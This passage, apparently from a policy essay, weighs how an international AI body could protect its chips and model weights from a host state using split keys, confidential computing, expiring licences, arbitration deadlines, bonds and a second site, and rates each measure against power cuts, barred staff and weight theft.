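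Under MacAskill's plan, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the weights, and any four could block decryption. This works only if each founder holds one share. Shamir's method also allows important members to hold more than one, and the United States might ask for shares in proportion to its equity. It would then hold about 78 per cent of the founders' shares and could decrypt the weights alone.

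### What happens when the model runs

A split key protects the weights only while they are stored. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that training produces the weights in usable form, and that the chips must decrypt them again whenever the model runs. If members use the model all day, usable weights will be on the host's territory the whole time.

Protected hardware partly closes this gap. Confidential computing keeps data in an isolated part of a machine that the machine's operator cannot read. On Nvidia's current chips, it protects the weights in memory and on the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The hardware can also send signed proof of which software it has loaded, a process called attestation.

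An AI body could combine attestation with a split key. The machine would prove that it was running the approved program, and three members would check the proof and send their shares of the key. The machine would then rebuild the key inside its protected area. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which only certain chips can decrypt a model.

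This should help against a dishonest technician, or a cloud company ordered by the host to copy files. It is much weaker against a host with physical access to the machines. In 2025 researchers extracted secrets from protected servers by attaching a device to their memory, and SecurityWeek reported that one of the attacks also broke attestation on Nvidia's chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope.

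According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a tightly guarded data centre makes these attacks harder, but a full fix needs new hardware. Guards offer little protection against the host if they answer to it. An AI body with its own guards inside inviolable premises could make secret tampering difficult, but after an open seizure the host could work on the machines for months. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it might need to break into only one device to extract the model.

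Attestation also depends on trust in the chipmaker's signature, so a host that could compel the chipmaker might be able to forge the proof. This is a particular worry for American chips in the United States. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of states could each make the tamper-resistant casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing that the other couldn't open.

Gekker and colleagues also propose a sealed device that would store the weights and do little except run the model. They think it is probably several years from production. Some of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations, but they are candid about the limits. For example, someone could still train an imitation from the model's answers, and the device wouldn't protect the weights during training.

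Another option is to split the running model between two countries, so that neither has all the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this mainly as a way to monitor how a model is used. The split model would be slow, because the sites would have to exchange messages for roughly every word it produced. If each round trip took a tenth of a second, each user would get at most about ten words per second. The host might also be able to train a replacement for a small missing part, so the other country would need to hold a large one.

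### Off switches and expiring licences

The host can already stop an AI body's work by cutting the power. MacAskill's switches would let the other founders stop it too, so a host that seized the campus couldn't count on using the campus.

But if any one founder can turn off the machines, each has a veto over all the work and could use it to win an unrelated trade dispute. If each of the nine had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. If three had to act together, the chance that at least three would be willing in the same year would be under 1 per cent. This assumes that founders decide independently, and allies often don't, so the real chance of finding three would be higher.

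MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse such switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder with 5 per cent of the chips could remove only 5 per cent of the compute, but the loss would be permanent even if the dispute were later settled.

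The host could also defeat a remote switch by cutting the cable before the signal arrived. Expiring licences would avoid this, because each chip would stop by itself unless it had a current licence signed by enough members. With a three-month licence, the host could use seized chips for up to three months. A one-day licence would reduce that to a day at most, but a day's network failure would then stop the whole campus.

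Aarne and Petrie discuss similar time limits for a proposed security processor on AI chips. They warn that if every state must sign each renewal, any one of them could demand concessions by threatening not to sign, and they suggest letting a majority extend the existing terms. Chips with expired licences could also be restricted to a short list of approved uses. For an AI body, this could mean running existing models but not training new ones, so members wouldn't lose services they relied on. Aarne and Petrie admit that early versions could hardly enforce such a list. Even a perfect licence wouldn't stop the host from running copied weights on ordinary chips.

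### Deadlines, deposits and a second seat

Legal terms can also reduce what a host gains from a breach, without requiring new hardware. Arbitration under existing host agreements can take months just to begin, but an AI body could appoint its arbitrators on the day it opened. They might have three days to issue an interim order about electricity and two weeks for one about a visa.

States have accepted tight deadlines before. If a coastal state wrongly keeps a foreign fishing boat after an offer of bail, the boat's home state can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The tribunal must schedule a hearing within 15 days and give its judgment within 14 days after the hearing ends.

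The host could also post a bond, meaning money in a third country's bank that the arbitrators could pay out after a breach. The 1981 settlement of the Tehran hostage crisis put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account in the Netherlands to pay successful American claimants, so they didn't have to search for Iranian property to seize. Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but later let the balance stay below that level. A bond therefore depends on the host's willingness to refill it.

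Fixed charges would spare an AI body a long argument about losses. If 100,000 idle chips waste $4.8 million a day, a $1 billion bond could cover a power cut of about 200 days. It could also cover a daily charge for each engineer waiting for an overdue visa. A bond would deter secret copying much less, because a host with a 10 per cent chance of being caught would expect to lose only $100 million of a $1 billion bond.

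Encrypted copies of the weights abroad would be safer than SWIFT's copy in Virginia, because if the key were split, the government of the country where they are stored couldn't read them. Members would still need chips to use a copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running its Kimi K3 model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). That is eight standard servers, which together use about 80 kilowatts. A small backup site could therefore keep a model of that size available to members, but it couldn't serve millions of users or train a successor.

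Agreeing on a second seat in advance would go further. The members would sign a full host agreement with another country at the start and equip a site there. The agreement with the main host would list events that let the body move at once, such as a forced entry, a week without power or a refusal to obey the arbitrators. The host would have no vote on whether one of these had happened. Because it had already accepted these terms, it could hardly complain later that it didn't get the kind of notice the International Court of Justice required in 1980.

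If the second site had 10,000 of the body's 100,000 chips, it would need about 12.5 megawatts. The chips could run models for members in normal times. After a breach, the body could continue training at roughly a tenth of its former speed.

### How far each measure helps

The table rates the measures against three things a host might do. The ratings are rough and assume members have enough money and agree with one another.

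| Measure | Barring people | Cutting power | Taking weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips spread among countries | Good, if staff can work at another site | Good, because the other sites keep running | Mixed: fewer chips to seize, but more places to steal a usable copy |
| Split key | No help | No help | Good for stored weights, none for running ones |
| Protected hardware | Slight, because barred inspectors can check software remotely | No help | Good against insiders, weak against the host |
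| Off switches or expiring licences | No help | No help, and they add new ways to stop work | Limit the use of seized chips, not copied weights |
| Arbitration with deadlines | Good | Fair, if the host obeys | Poor |
| Bond | Good | Good | Poor unless someone detects the theft |
| Encrypted copies abroad | No help | Fair, if the other site has chips | Members keep the model, but so does the thief |
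| Second seat | Good | Good | Members keep the model, but so does the thief |

A second site with its own host agreement seems the best protection against visa refusals and power cuts, because the body wouldn't have to wait for the first host to change its mind. Theft of the weights is much harder to counter. The body could make it slower and easier to notice by combining a split key, protected hardware and its own guards, but a capable host that controlled the site could probably still get the weights if it was willing to act openly.

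### What the measures cost

Dividing one training run among distant sites slows work the most. Training at one site and running models elsewhere avoids most of this slowdown. A split key adds less delay than it seems to, since members could approve a whole month's use at once. But the longer the period they approve, the longer the usable weights are on the host's territory.

Some protections against the host also make the body easier for others to attack. For example, a hacker who got into one founder's off switch could stop all the machines. Key shares would also be in several capitals, some with weaker security than the host's. The body could replace the shares regularly without changing the key, as Shamir explains, so that a spy couldn't combine an old stolen share with a new one.

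Political acceptance may be the hardest to secure, because the state with the most compute has the least reason to give up control. MacAskill argues that the United States would gain money, talent and a secure chip supply from its partners, who could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions. It is plausible that the United States would accept the voting rules on these terms, but less plausible that it would accept the switches, which would let foreign leaders turn off data centres on American soil. MacAskill is also less sure than he was that an international AGI project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

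A smaller host might accept stricter terms in return for a campus it couldn't afford alone. Its partners would have the most bargaining power before they chose the site and shipped the chips. Deadlines, encrypted copies and a second seat rely on existing law and technology, so the members could demand them in the first host agreement and add better hardware when it becomes available.
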